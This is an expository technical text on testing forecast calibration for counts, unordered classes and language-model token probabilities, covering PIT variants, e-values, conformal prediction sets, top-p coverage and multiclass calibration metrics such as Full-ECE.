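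Auto-calibrated forecasts also pass the double PIT check. This check is equivalent to the randomised PIT check for continuous quantities and yes-or-no outcomes. In 2026, Resin and colleagues proved that for other discrete outcomes, a forecast can pass either check and fail the other.

Their first counterexample has three equally common forecasts. In terms of programs with 0, 1 or 2 errors:

| Programs | Forecast | Truth |
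|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| Group B | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Group C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 |

The forecasts for groups A and C are badly wrong, but the double PIT check cannot detect the errors in these forecasts. For example, $F(Y)$ equals 0.5 for programs in group A with no errors and for programs in group C with one error. The first kind never occurs and the second is three times as common as predicted, so the total number of programs with $F(Y) = 0.5$ exactly matches the prediction. The randomised PIT reveals the problem, because 17%, 33%, 17% and 33% of its values fall in the four successive quarters of the scale.

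The second counterexample has six equally common forecasts:

| Forecast | Truth |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |

Here the randomised PIT is perfectly uniform, but the double PIT check fails. $F(Y)$ is at most 0.4 in only 25% of cases, when it should be in 26.7%. An analyst would need about 2,800 cases for this gap to reach twice its standard error, so in practice both checks could easily miss these errors.

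Resin and colleagues suggest that the two checks might complement each other. The first counterexample supports this, since the randomised PIT reveals large errors that the double PIT misses. The second supports it less strongly, because the double PIT detects the errors only with a lot of data.

### Tests based on scores

Some tests avoid the PIT by comparing the forecaster's average score with the average expected if the forecasts are right. If the program forecast is right, the log score is 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is 0.56.

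Suppose that out of 100 programs, 50 have no errors, 30 have one and 20 have two. The average log score is 1.08. If the forecast is right, the standard error is 0.056, so the score is 3.2 standard errors above its expected value and the tester can reject the forecast. When the forecasts differ from case to case, the tester sums the expected scores and variances over all cases.

The same method works with the ranked probability score or the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the mean and variance of each forecast. In simulations, these tests controlled the rate of false alarms and had reasonable power.

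A score test reduces each forecast to one number, so it can miss miscalibration that leaves the average score unchanged. If the true probabilities were 0.76, 0.04 and 0.20, the average log score would again be 0.90, and the test would almost certainly fail to detect that programs with two errors are twice as common as predicted. The non-randomised PIT histogram would show the problem clearly, because its first three bars would be too high and its fourth almost empty.

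### Checking forecasts as the outcomes arrive

The tests so far assume that the analyst fixes the number of cases in advance. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary p-value calculated then is invalid because the decision to stop depended on the data. But if the forecaster waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and the full-year histogram may look flat.

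Their solution uses *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. It works like a bet against the forecaster. For example, a tester might start with $1 and bet that the randomised PIT will be below 0.5. The bet multiplies the money by 1.5 if the tester is right and by 0.5 otherwise. If the PIT is uniform, the tester breaks even on average.

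The tester reinvests everything in the next bet. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore look at the total every day and reject the forecasts as soon as it reaches $20. With this bet, eight values in a row below 0.5 would be enough to reject them.

Arnold and colleagues still use random numbers for counts, since they bet on the randomised PIT or on ranks with randomly broken ties. A tester could avoid the noise by betting on the count itself. Someone who suspects that the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can divide the first set by the second, which gives payoffs of 0.83, 1 and 2. If the forecast is right, the expected payoff is

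$$0.6\times0.83+0.3\times1+0.1\times2=1,$$

so this is also an e-value. The difficulty is to choose bets that make money quickly when the forecasts are wrong, without knowing in advance how they are wrong.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

When data are scarce, statisticians often have to check a model on the same data they used to fit it. They leave out one observation, predict it from the rest, and repeat this for every observation, so that they never test a forecast on an outcome that helped to produce it.

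The resulting PIT values are not independent, because any two of the forecasts rely on nearly the same data. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) shows that this dependence is stronger for complex models and small datasets. The dependence makes standard tests of uniformity reject too rarely. In the paper's simulations, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejected a correct model at most 0.2% of the time.

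They propose three tests that allow for the dependence, including one for discrete PIT values. The discrete test starts from the rank of each observation among values simulated from the model. At each of several points $z$ on the scale, it compares the number of PIT values up to $z$ with a binomial distribution, which gives a p-value. It then combines the $n$ p-values into

$$T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tan\bigl((0.5-p_i)\pi\bigr).$$

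A very small p-value makes $T$ very large. For large values of $T$, its distribution under a correct model is approximately known even when the p-values depend on each other. The discrete test was still conservative, with false alarms in 0.1% to 4.2% of simulations instead of 5%.

This proposal covers discrete PIT values but does not settle the dispute about counts. The values it covers are discrete because the analyst simulates a limited number of draws, and the binomial comparison requires all ranks to be equally likely. An observed count often ties with many of the draws, so the ranks are not equally likely unless the analyst breaks the ties at random. Tesso and Vehtari used the randomised PIT in their experiments with count models. One of their other tests had less of an advantage on binomial data, and they suspect the randomisation caused this.

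### When almost every outcome is zero

For a correct forecast, the random numbers account for a share

$$\sum_y f(y)^3$$

of the variance of the randomised PIT. This follows because a count with probability $f(y)$ spreads over an interval of that length, and the variance within the interval is $f(y)^2/12$. Averaging over the counts gives $\sum_y f(y)^3/12$, while the total variance is 1/12.

| Forecast | Share of variance due to random numbers |
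|---|---|
| Poisson with a mean of 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 73% |
| 0.99, 0.007, 0.003 | 97% |

Once zero has a probability of about 0.8, more than half of the variance is noise.

Removing the noise helps, but it cannot add information that the data lack. Suppose a shop gets the third forecast for each of 1,000 days, and sells nothing on 900 days, one unit on 50 and two units on 50. The forecast was right about the zeros but predicted only 30 days with two sales. In a histogram with ten bars, the zeros fill the first nine bars with about 100 days each, and the other 100 days fill the last. The non-randomised histogram is exactly flat, and it would be just as flat if the shop had sold two units on all of the 100 days in the last bar.

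A test that does not use histogram bars can be better at detecting the fault. The largest gap between the actual and expected cumulative shares is 0.02, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the randomised PIT rejects the forecast at the 5% level only if the gap is at least about 0.043. Without the random numbers, the threshold falls to roughly 0.02, so the test would still often miss the fault.

The forecast's error is much easier to detect if the analyst sets aside the days with no sales. Among the 100 days with sales, the forecast implies that exactly two units would sell on 30 days. This actually happened on 50 days, which is more than four standard errors higher.

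*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) recommends a rootogram when there are few distinct counts or when zeros are far more common than ones. The rootogram's vertical axis has a square-root scale, which keeps rare counts visible. The paper's version also shows the range of frequencies the model predicts for each count and highlights any observed frequency outside it. In the shop example, the days with two sales would stand out.

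Their example is the number of cockroaches caught in traps in city apartments. They used PIT values to test whether a smooth curve represented the counts well. Many traps caught none, and these zeros produced ties that pushed the plot outside its limits at the left edge, although the curve fitted the larger counts well.

For the simpler question of whether a trap catches any cockroaches, Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a reliability diagram in which an algorithm chooses the bins. It merges neighbouring bins until the observed frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises, so the analyst need not choose how many bins to use. A shop could use this diagram to check its predicted chances of a sale, then check the predicted number of units on days with sales. If only ten days in 1,000 have any sales, though, those days are too few for any method to check the number of units well.

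### Choosing a check

For high counts, randomising the PIT hardly matters because it adds so little noise. For low counts, the non-randomised PIT is the better default for a histogram because it shows the same average pattern without the noise. It is also better for a formal test if the analyst can simulate the distribution of the test statistic. The randomised PIT is still useful with software that expects uniform values, but the analyst should repeat the randomisation many times. E-values suit forecasters who want to monitor a system and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

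It is less clear when the double PIT or a score test is worth adding. Resin and colleagues' results are purely theoretical, and Kheifets and Velasco included neither method in their simulations. To settle this, researchers could build known faults into count forecasts, such as too little spread or too few large counts, and vary the share of zeros. They could then compare how often each check detects each fault at the same false alarm rate.

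## Whether rank checks work when outcomes have no order

Classes and tokens have no natural order, but computers store them as numbers, so an analyst can always calculate a PIT and draw the histogram. The histogram's shape then depends on the number of classes and the order in which the analyst lists them.

### Two outcomes

With only two outcomes, a flat histogram of the randomised PIT proves auto-calibration, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* showed. Suppose a spam filter gives some emails a probability $p$ of being spam, and a share $g$ of them are spam. If the analyst numbers spam as 1 and genuine email as 2, the spam spreads over the stretch from 0 to $p$ and the genuine email over the rest. For these emails, the histogram has a height of

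$$\frac{g}{p}\ \text{ to the left of } p \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-g}{1-p}\ \text{ to the right.}$$

The heights are equal only if $g=p$. Otherwise the histogram has a step at $p$, and emails with other forecasts cannot cancel it because their steps are elsewhere. The combined histogram is therefore flat only if every forecast is right.

The numbering doesn't matter either. If the analyst numbers genuine email as 1 instead, the histogram is a mirror image of the original.

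### Three outcomes

Neither result survives a third class. Each forecast now has two possible steps, and steps from different forecasts can fall in the same place and cancel. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) gives an example with three equally common forecasts, shown here as photos:

| Forecast (cat, dog, rabbit) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
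| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

All three forecasts are wrong. Whether the randomised PIT reveals this depends on the order of the animals:

| Order | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, rabbit | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cat, rabbit, dog | 25% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Dog, cat, rabbit | 20% | 35% | 20% | 25% |

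An analyst who lists the classes alphabetically in English would pass this classifier, but one who lists them alphabetically in German (*Hund, Kaninchen, Katze*) would get the second row in reverse and fail it.

The classifier is also marginally calibrated, since it assigns each animal an average probability of one third and each appears in a third of the photos. The example therefore confirmed Gneiting and Ranjan's conjecture that, with three or more outcomes, a forecaster can pass both the PIT check and the marginal check without being auto-calibrated.

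### Checking every order

Resin and colleagues define three versions of probabilistic calibration for unordered classes:

- **Full:** the randomised PIT is uniform for every order of the classes.
- **Partial:** it is uniform for at least one order.
- **Average:** its distribution is uniform after averaging over all orders.

The animal classifier is partially calibrated, but it is not fully calibrated or calibrated on average. Partial calibration is weak evidence, because an analyst who tries enough orders of the outcomes may find one that makes the classifier pass.

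Full calibration is impractical to check when there are many classes, because $k$ classes can be put in $k!$ orders. Reversing an order only mirrors the histogram, so an analyst can skip half of them, but ten classes still leave 1,814,400 orders to check. Resin and colleagues suggest trying several orders, possibly chosen at random.

Average calibration is easier to check, because the analyst can draw a new random order for each case. However, averaging over orders can hide errors that a fixed order would reveal. The spam filter from the earlier example gives half of all emails an 80% chance of being spam, when all of them are, and the other half a 20% chance, when 40% are. With spam listed first, the histogram has a height of 1.6 at the left edge and 0.4 at the right edge, so the filter clearly fails. With random orders, the two edges average out and the histogram is flat. For two classes,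 average calibration is only as strong as confidence calibration.

### A classifier that passes in every order

Even full calibration does not make the probabilities reliable. Resin and colleagues prove this with six equally common forecasts:

| Forecast (class 1, 2, 3) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 14/15, 1/30, 1/30 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/5, 8/15, 4/15 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
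| 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 4/15, 1/5, 8/15 |
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 4/15, 8/15, 1/5 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1/5, 4/5 |

In three of the rows, the top class has probability 2/3 and occurs with frequencies of 14/15, 2/3 and 4/5, which average 4/5. In the other three rows, the top class has probability 1/2 but occurs only 1/5 of the time.

The histogram is still flat for every order of the classes, because the errors cancel. For example, with the classes in the order 1, 2, 3, the share of PIT values between 0 and 1/6 is 23%, 7%, 17%, 27%, 27% and 0% for the six forecasts. The average is 17%, or one sixth, which is the share in that range when the histogram is flat.

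### Ordering by probability

A different approach is to let each forecast set its own order, from the most probable class to the least probable. If a classifier gives a photo probabilities of 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for rabbit, dog gets the stretch from 0 to 0.6, cat gets 0.6 to 0.9, and rabbit gets 0.9 to 1. The analyst then draws a random point within the stretch of the animal that the photo actually shows:

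$$R=\sum_{k:\,f(k)>f(y)} f(k)+v\,f(y),$$

where $v$ is again uniform between 0 and 1. If two classes have the same probability, the analyst orders them at random.

$R$ is uniform if the classifier is auto-calibrated, for the same reason the randomised PIT is. Photos with the same forecast share an order, so each class keeps the same stretch across those photos, and auto-calibration makes the class's frequency among them equal to the length of that stretch. The proof works for any order that depends only on the forecast.

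This check detects miscalibration in the six forecasts that passed in every fixed order. With the scale divided into six equal bins, the sorted histogram has heights of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.1. The check also detects it in the animal classifier, which gives its top class a probability of 0.5 when that class occurs 60% of the time.

But sorting discards the names of the classes, so errors for different classes can cancel. The spam filter passes because it is confidence calibrated. The six wrong forecasts by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, which passed all the weaker class checks, also give a perfectly flat histogram because, averaged over the six, the classes given probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 occur exactly that often.

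Drawing a separate sorted histogram for each top class would reveal both errors. When the filter's top class is spam, the filter is right every time instead of 80% of the time. In the other example, when the top class is class 3, the least likely class occurs 20% of the time instead of 10%.

### Adaptive prediction sets

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) uses the same ordering to make shortlists of classes, called *adaptive prediction sets*. For the forecast 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, the smallest list with at least a 50% chance of containing the right class has only the class with probability 0.6. Because 60% is above the 50% target, the randomised version of the method leaves the list empty one time in six. If the probabilities are correct, the list then contains the right class exactly $\tfrac56\times0.6=50\%$ of the time.

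For each case with a known outcome, the lowest target at which the list would include the right class has the same distribution as $R$, so it is uniform if the probabilities are correct.

*Conformal prediction* can still give valid lists, however bad the probabilities are. The analyst calculates these numbers on data that the classifier did not train on, finds the value that 90% of them fall below, and uses it as the target for new cases. With a small correction for sample size, the new lists contain the right class at least 90% of the time on average. The method assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

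Valid lists therefore do not show that a classifier is calibrated. The adjusted target is more informative. If the analyst has to aim for 97% to reach 90%, the classifier is overconfident.

### Top-p sampling

Language models often use a similar list to generate text. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) defines *top-p* or *nucleus* sampling as sorting the tokens by probability and keeping the smallest set whose total probability is at least $p$. The system then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and samples a token from the set.

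If the model's probabilities are right, the next token of a real text should fall in the top-p set at least a fraction $p$ of the time. The fraction will usually be higher than $p$, because the last token added takes the set's total probability past $p$. With token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $p=0.7$, the set contains the first two tokens and covers 90% of cases.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested this on OPT, an older family of open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They collected about 246,000 next-token predictions on sentences from Wikipedia. For each prediction, they added up the probabilities of all tokens at least as likely as the one that came next. They found the threshold that 90% of these sums did not exceed, and called a model overconfident if that threshold was above 0.9. All the models were overconfident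 at this level and at every other level they tried. Overconfidence was greatest when the predictions were most concentrated, and slightly greater in larger models.

However, a perfect model can fail this test. The sums include the whole probability of the actual token, so they are plain PIT values with the tokens sorted by probability, and these are too high on average. Suppose a perfect model always gives its top token a probability of 0.95. The sum is 0.95 in 95% of cases, so the threshold is 0.95 and the test classifies the model as overconfident.

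The distortion is largest when one token has most of the probability, which is also where Ravfogel and colleagues found the most overconfidence. If larger models make more concentrated predictions, the distortion could also explain the trend with model size. Adding a random fraction of the actual token's probability, as in the formula for $R$, would remove the distortion.

Ravfogel and colleagues also counted how often the top-0.9 set contained the actual token, and reported that it did so less than 90% of the time. This is a better test of overconfidence, because a perfect model would fall below 90% only by chance.

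Newer tests show that good average coverage can hide poor coverage on some predictions. In *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), nucleus sampling seemed to achieve most of its coverage through sets of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens. A set that large almost always contains the correct token, so it can raise the average enough to offset small sets that omit the correct token too often. In a language-modelling test, coverage remained below the target for some groups of predictions with similar set sizes.

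*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) tested Google's Gemma-2B on the first token of answers to reading-comprehension questions. Covering 90% of the answers required raising the threshold to 0.985, which produced prediction sets of 847 tokens on average. Overconfidence could explain this result, but the scoring may also contribute, because it counts the model as wrong if it would begin with "The" when the reference answer begins with a name.

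One experiment reduced the prediction sets to 4.3 tokens by excluding most of the vocabulary and dividing the model's scores by 0.1, which makes its probabilities far more extreme. Coverage was still 89.7%, so the sets worked even with badly distorted probabilities. But changing the scores without excluding any tokens lowered coverage to 76.4%. Conformal prediction should prevent such a large drop if the threshold is recalculated, which casts doubt on how the experiment was carried out.

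Coverage of single tokens also doesn't ensure similar coverage of longer texts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *COVER* that, for one earlier method, a guarantee of $1-\alpha$ per token becomes only $(1-\alpha)^L$ for a text of $L$ tokens. A 90% guarantee per token therefore falls to about 12% for a text of 20 tokens.

### Rosenblatt's transformation

The statistician Murray Rosenblatt extended the PIT to sequences in 1952. For continuous variables, his transformation calculates the cumulative probability of each value given all the earlier ones. If the sequence follows the predicted distribution, these probabilities are independent and uniform.

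Rammal, Zhou and Diggavi (2024), in *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility*, apply this to text. To estimate how much a dataset is worth to a language model's owner, they measure how far the distribution of the transformed tokens is from uniform, reasoning that text the model could have written itself is worth little.

Tokens are discrete, so Rosenblatt's theorem does not apply to them. Without a correction, even text written by the model would fail the test, just as perfect count forecasts fail the plain PIT check.

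Rammal and colleagues solve this by adding noise. They number the tokens in the vocabulary, subtract a random number between 0 and 1 from the number of each token in the text, and join the steps of the cumulative function with straight lines. This is equivalent to the randomised PIT:

$$Z_i=F(x_i-1\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})+v_i\,p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

(One version of their formula mistakenly uses the probability of the token before $x_i$ in the vocabulary. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would give 0.9 instead of 0.75 for the midpoint of the second token.)

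The noise restores both parts of the theorem. If the text comes from the model, $Z_i$ is uniform whatever the earlier tokens were. The earlier $Z$ values depend only on those tokens and their own noise, so $Z_i$ is independent of them.

Even with the noise, the numbering of the tokens is arbitrary. Rammal and colleagues prove that if the model always makes the same prediction, the distance of the $Z$ values from uniform equals the distance between the true and predicted distributions under any numbering. For predictions that change with the context, they prove only that the distance from uniform is no larger than the average distance between the distributions. It can be much smaller, because errors in different contexts can cancel. For the animal classifier, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of distance between distributions) is 0.13, but the histogram's divergence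 from uniform is 0 in one order and 0.03 in the others.

Their results with Meta's LLaMA2-7B suggest that this matters in practice:

| Text | Measured distance from uniform |
|---|---|
| Written by the model, top-p sampling | 0.01 |
| Written by the model, other sampling settings | 0.02 |
| Random characters | 0.17 |
| Random tokens | 0.26 |
| New text by people | 0.34 |

The method recognised the model's own text, even when the sampling settings differed from the assumed ones. But it rated random tokens as closer to the model's writing than real articles were, although random tokens are far less plausible. The result for real articles is not a fair test of the model's calibration either, because Rammal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling with $p=0.9$, and so compared the articles with a sharpened and truncated version of the model's probabilities.

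Sorting the tokens from most to least probable at each step would remove the dependence on how the vocabulary is numbered. The values would still be uniform and independent for text sampled from the model. Tokens picked at random from the vocabulary would almost all have values near 1, since nearly every token is far down the list. The share of values below 0.9 would also measure top-0.9 coverage without the excess that comes from including the whole of the last token.

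### Ranking whole replies

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) rank whole replies instead of single tokens. Their test checks whether a company that sells access to an open model runs that model or a cheaper version. For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the company and many from their own copy of the model. The auditor scores each reply by how far down its tokens are, on a logarithmic scale, in the copy's lists of possible next tokens, sorted from most to least likely. The auditor then ranks the company's reply among the others by score, breaking ties at random. If the two models are identical, the ranks should be uniform.

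Any score gives a valid test, but some detect differences better than others. Zhu and colleagues tried five and found that this score separated models best. With the same number of queries to the company, their test detected compressed, fine-tuned and substituted models better than two alternatives did.

They also argue that if no two replies have the same score, uniform ranks prove the models are identical. This is true for a single prompt, but the auditor gets only one reply to each of many prompts. If the company's model scores too high on coding questions and too low on general ones, the combined ranks can still look uniform. An auditor who suspects this could test each type of prompt separately.

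## Whether calibration over a whole vocabulary can be tested

Rank checks can miss errors that cancel across different forecasts. Auto-calibration leaves no room for such cancelling, but to check it directly, a tester needs many cases with the same forecast. If the tester rounds probabilities to tenths, $k$ classes allow

$$\binom{k+9}{10}$$

different forecasts. That is 66 for three classes and 92,378 for ten. If all 92,378 were equally common, about 90% of the cases in a test set of 10,000 would have a forecast that no other case shared. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{40}$ forecasts, even though rounding to tenths turns most of the probabilities into zeros.

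### Why a cleverer test does not help

Grouping identical forecasts is only the most obvious method. Gopalan and colleagues proved that every other method also needs an enormous number of cases in the worst case. They define a forecaster's distance from auto-calibration as

$$d=\inf_u\ \mathbb{E}\sum_y |u(y)-f(y)|,$$

where $u$ can be any auto-calibrated forecast of the same outcomes. In other words, $d$ is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts auto-calibrated. Unlike the ECE, it changes only slightly when the forecasts do. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the tiny change that raised the exact ECE from 0 to 0.499 raises $d$ to at most 0.002.

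Suppose a test passes auto-calibrated forecasters at least two thirds of the time, and fails forecasters with a distance of $\alpha$ or more at least two thirds of the time. If $k$ is large enough, the test needs at least

$$\left(\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)^{(k-1)/2}$$

cases, where $c$ is a fixed constant. If $\alpha$ is a quarter of $c$, for example, each extra class doubles this minimum, and 20 extra classes multiply it by about a million.

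The proof compares two forecasters who use each forecast on the same long list equally often. For the first, every outcome is a fresh draw from the forecast, so the forecaster is auto-calibrated. For the second, the outcome is drawn from the forecast the first time that forecast appears, and is the same every time it recurs. The second forecaster is far from calibrated, because each forecast should have given a single class a probability of 100%. But a tester cannot distinguish the two forecasters until some forecast appears twice.

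If there are $N$ possible forecasts, a repeat becomes likely after roughly $\sqrt{N}$ cases, as with shared birthdays. With 92,378 possible forecasts, there is an even chance of a repeat after about 360 cases, though subtler errors take many more cases to detect. The number of clearly different forecasts grows exponentially with the number of classes, so the number of cases needed for a repeat does too.

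This is a worst case. The second forecaster is designed to be erratic, so two similar forecasts can be followed by completely different outcomes. A tester who assumes that the errors follow a simple pattern, such as probabilities that are all too extreme, can detect that pattern with a modest amount of data, but the test may miss every other kind of error.

Calculating a distance of this kind can be hard even when the true probabilities are known. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. The number of samples needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs. For a language model, the inputs are all the texts that could come before the next token.

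### Conditions that need less data

Gopalan and colleagues propose *projected smooth calibration* as a compromise. It is designed for people who add probabilities together. The error is the largest possible value of

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\sum_y w_y(f)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{Y=y\}-f(y)\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

Each weight $w_y$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends on a single weighted sum of the probabilities, such as the total for cats and dogs. It must also change gradually with that sum. If the error is small, the total probability of any set of classes is close to a calibrated forecast for that set. Measuring this error would therefore reveal the problem with the four-animal classifier, whose probabilities were calibrated for each animal but not for "cat or dog".

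The number of cases and the computing time grow as $k^{O(1/\alpha)}$, where $k$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ is the error the check should detect. This is polynomial in $k$ but can still be impractical. If the exponent were exactly $1/\alpha$, detecting an error of 0.1 would take $10^{10}$ cases with ten classes and about $10^{47}$ with 50,000 tokens. Gopalan and colleagues also show that the requirement becomes exponential again if the weights can be any gradually changing function of the whole forecast.

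Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, change how the errors add up instead. They round the forecasts and group those that round to the same values. For each group $v$ and class $j$, let $e_{v,j}$ be the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the class, multiplied by the group's share of all cases. Their error is

$$\Bigl(\sum_{v,j} e_{v,j}^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

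With $p=1$, this is an ECE for the full distribution. As $p$ grows, it approaches the largest single $e_{v,j}$. For any $p$ above 1, Bairaktari and Nguyen can correct a classifier until its error is at most $\varepsilon$, with little loss of accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes

$$\left(\frac{2^{1/(p-1)}}{\varepsilon^{p/(p-1)}}\right)^2$$

cases. For an error of 0.1, that is 40,000 cases with $p=2$, but about $10^{28}$ with $p=1.1$.

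The method needs less data because rare groups contribute almost nothing to the error when $p$ is well above 1. But with many classes, nearly all groups are rare. Suppose a classifier uses all 92,378 ten-class forecasts equally often, and each one is 0.1 too high for one class and 0.1 too low for another. With $p=1$ the error is 0.2, but with $p=2$ it is only about 0.0005, even though every forecast is miscalibrated.

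### Decision calibration

Another way to need less data is to ignore errors that would not affect anyone's decisions. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a classifier *decision calibrated* if decision-makers can correctly predict their average losses from its forecasts. Let $\delta$ be a rule that turns a forecast into an action, and $\ell$ the loss from each combination of outcome and action. The condition is

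$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat Y,\delta(f))=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y,\delta(f)),$$

where $\hat Y$ is a random draw from the forecast and $Y$ is the actual outcome. It must hold for every loss in a chosen set, combined with every rule that would be best for some loss in the set if the forecasts were right. Decision-makers whose losses are in the set then know what to expect on average. They also cannot do better by switching to one of the other rules.

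The usual definitions of calibration correspond to different sets of losses. Confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name a class or say "I don't know". They lose nothing for naming the right class, 1 for naming the wrong one, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for declining to answer. A phone keyboard that suggests either one word or nothing faces this kind of decision. Auto-calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for all possible losses.

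Zhao and colleagues' main result is that the number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of classes and actions if the number of actions is limited. Their correction method improved decisions more than existing methods did when applied to image classifiers for skin lesions and everyday objects.

The classifier with six wrong forecasts, which passed all the weaker class checks, also meets this condition for the earlier treatment alone, even though the treatment harms one group of patients. The treatment adds one unit of health for disease 1 and removes two for disease 2. The doctor treats patients with the forecasts (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and expects an average benefit of 0.25. The true benefits are −0.2 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, which also average 0.25.

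A different treatment reveals the error. Suppose it gives patients with disease 3 one unit of benefit, takes one unit from patients with disease 2, and also lowers every patient's benefit by 0.45. Only patients with the forecast 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 have a positive expected benefit, of 0.05, but their true average benefit is −0.05. A check that covers all decisions between two actions would therefore detect the classifier's error.

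Such a check needs relatively few cases, but the search for the decision with the largest error is probably too slow. Gopalan and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can complete it in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the sharp threshold at which a decision-maker switches from one action to another. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm makes this switch gradual, but they did not prove that the algorithm always works.

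*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) finds a similar benefit from gradual switching when the losses are more complicated. With sharp switching, the number of cases required grows with the number of features needed to describe the outcomes. Gradual switching removes this dependence.

### Top-token ECE and Full-ECE

Researchers who test language models mostly measure ECE only for the top-ranked token. But a system that samples its text often picks other tokens, so their probabilities matter too. Checking each token separately is difficult because many tokens rarely or never appear in the test data. In *Full-ECE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens in a test set of 5,000 sentences and found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared no more than ten times.

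Their solution is to pool all the tokens. They sort every probability in every forecast into bins, whichever token it belongs to. For each bin, they compare the number of times one of these tokens came next with the sum of the probabilities. With $n$ predictions, their binned formula is equivalent to

$$\text{Full-ECE}=\frac1n\sum_m \bigl|\,\text{occurrences in bin } m-\text{total probability in bin } m\,\bigr|.$$

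Suppose that on 100 occasions a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they come next 60, 10 and 30 times respectively. The top-token ECE is zero, because the top token occurs as often as predicted. If the three probabilities fall in different bins, the Full-ECE is $(0+20+20)/100=0.4$.

Liu and colleagues also give a sampling-based definition that does not match this formula. They imagine drawing tokens from the forecast and checking whether each is right as often as its probability implies. Likely tokens are drawn more often, so their errors should count for more. In the example, this weighting gives $0.3\times0.2+0.1\times0.2=0.08$ instead of 0.4. Two researchers who both report "Full-ECE" could therefore get very different numbers.

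Liu and colleagues call the underlying condition "full calibration", a name that other researchers use for auto-calibration. It is much weaker than auto-calibration, and weaker even than class-wise calibration, because errors on different tokens can cancel. Suppose a model always gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.20 |
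| his | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| her | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Tokens given a probability of 0.4 come next 40% of the time on average, and those given 0.1 come next 10% of the time. The Full-ECE is therefore zero, although every probability is wrong. The model isn't even marginally calibrated, so comparing each common token's average probability with its frequency would reveal the problem.

Errors can also cancel among the least likely tokens, because nearly all the probabilities in a forecast are close to zero. Kotla and Kotla checked Google's Gemma-2B on 1,000 samples and found that 198,432 tokens never received a probability above 0.00001. With ten equal-width bins, all of these fall in the lowest bin, along with every other token with a probability below 0.1.

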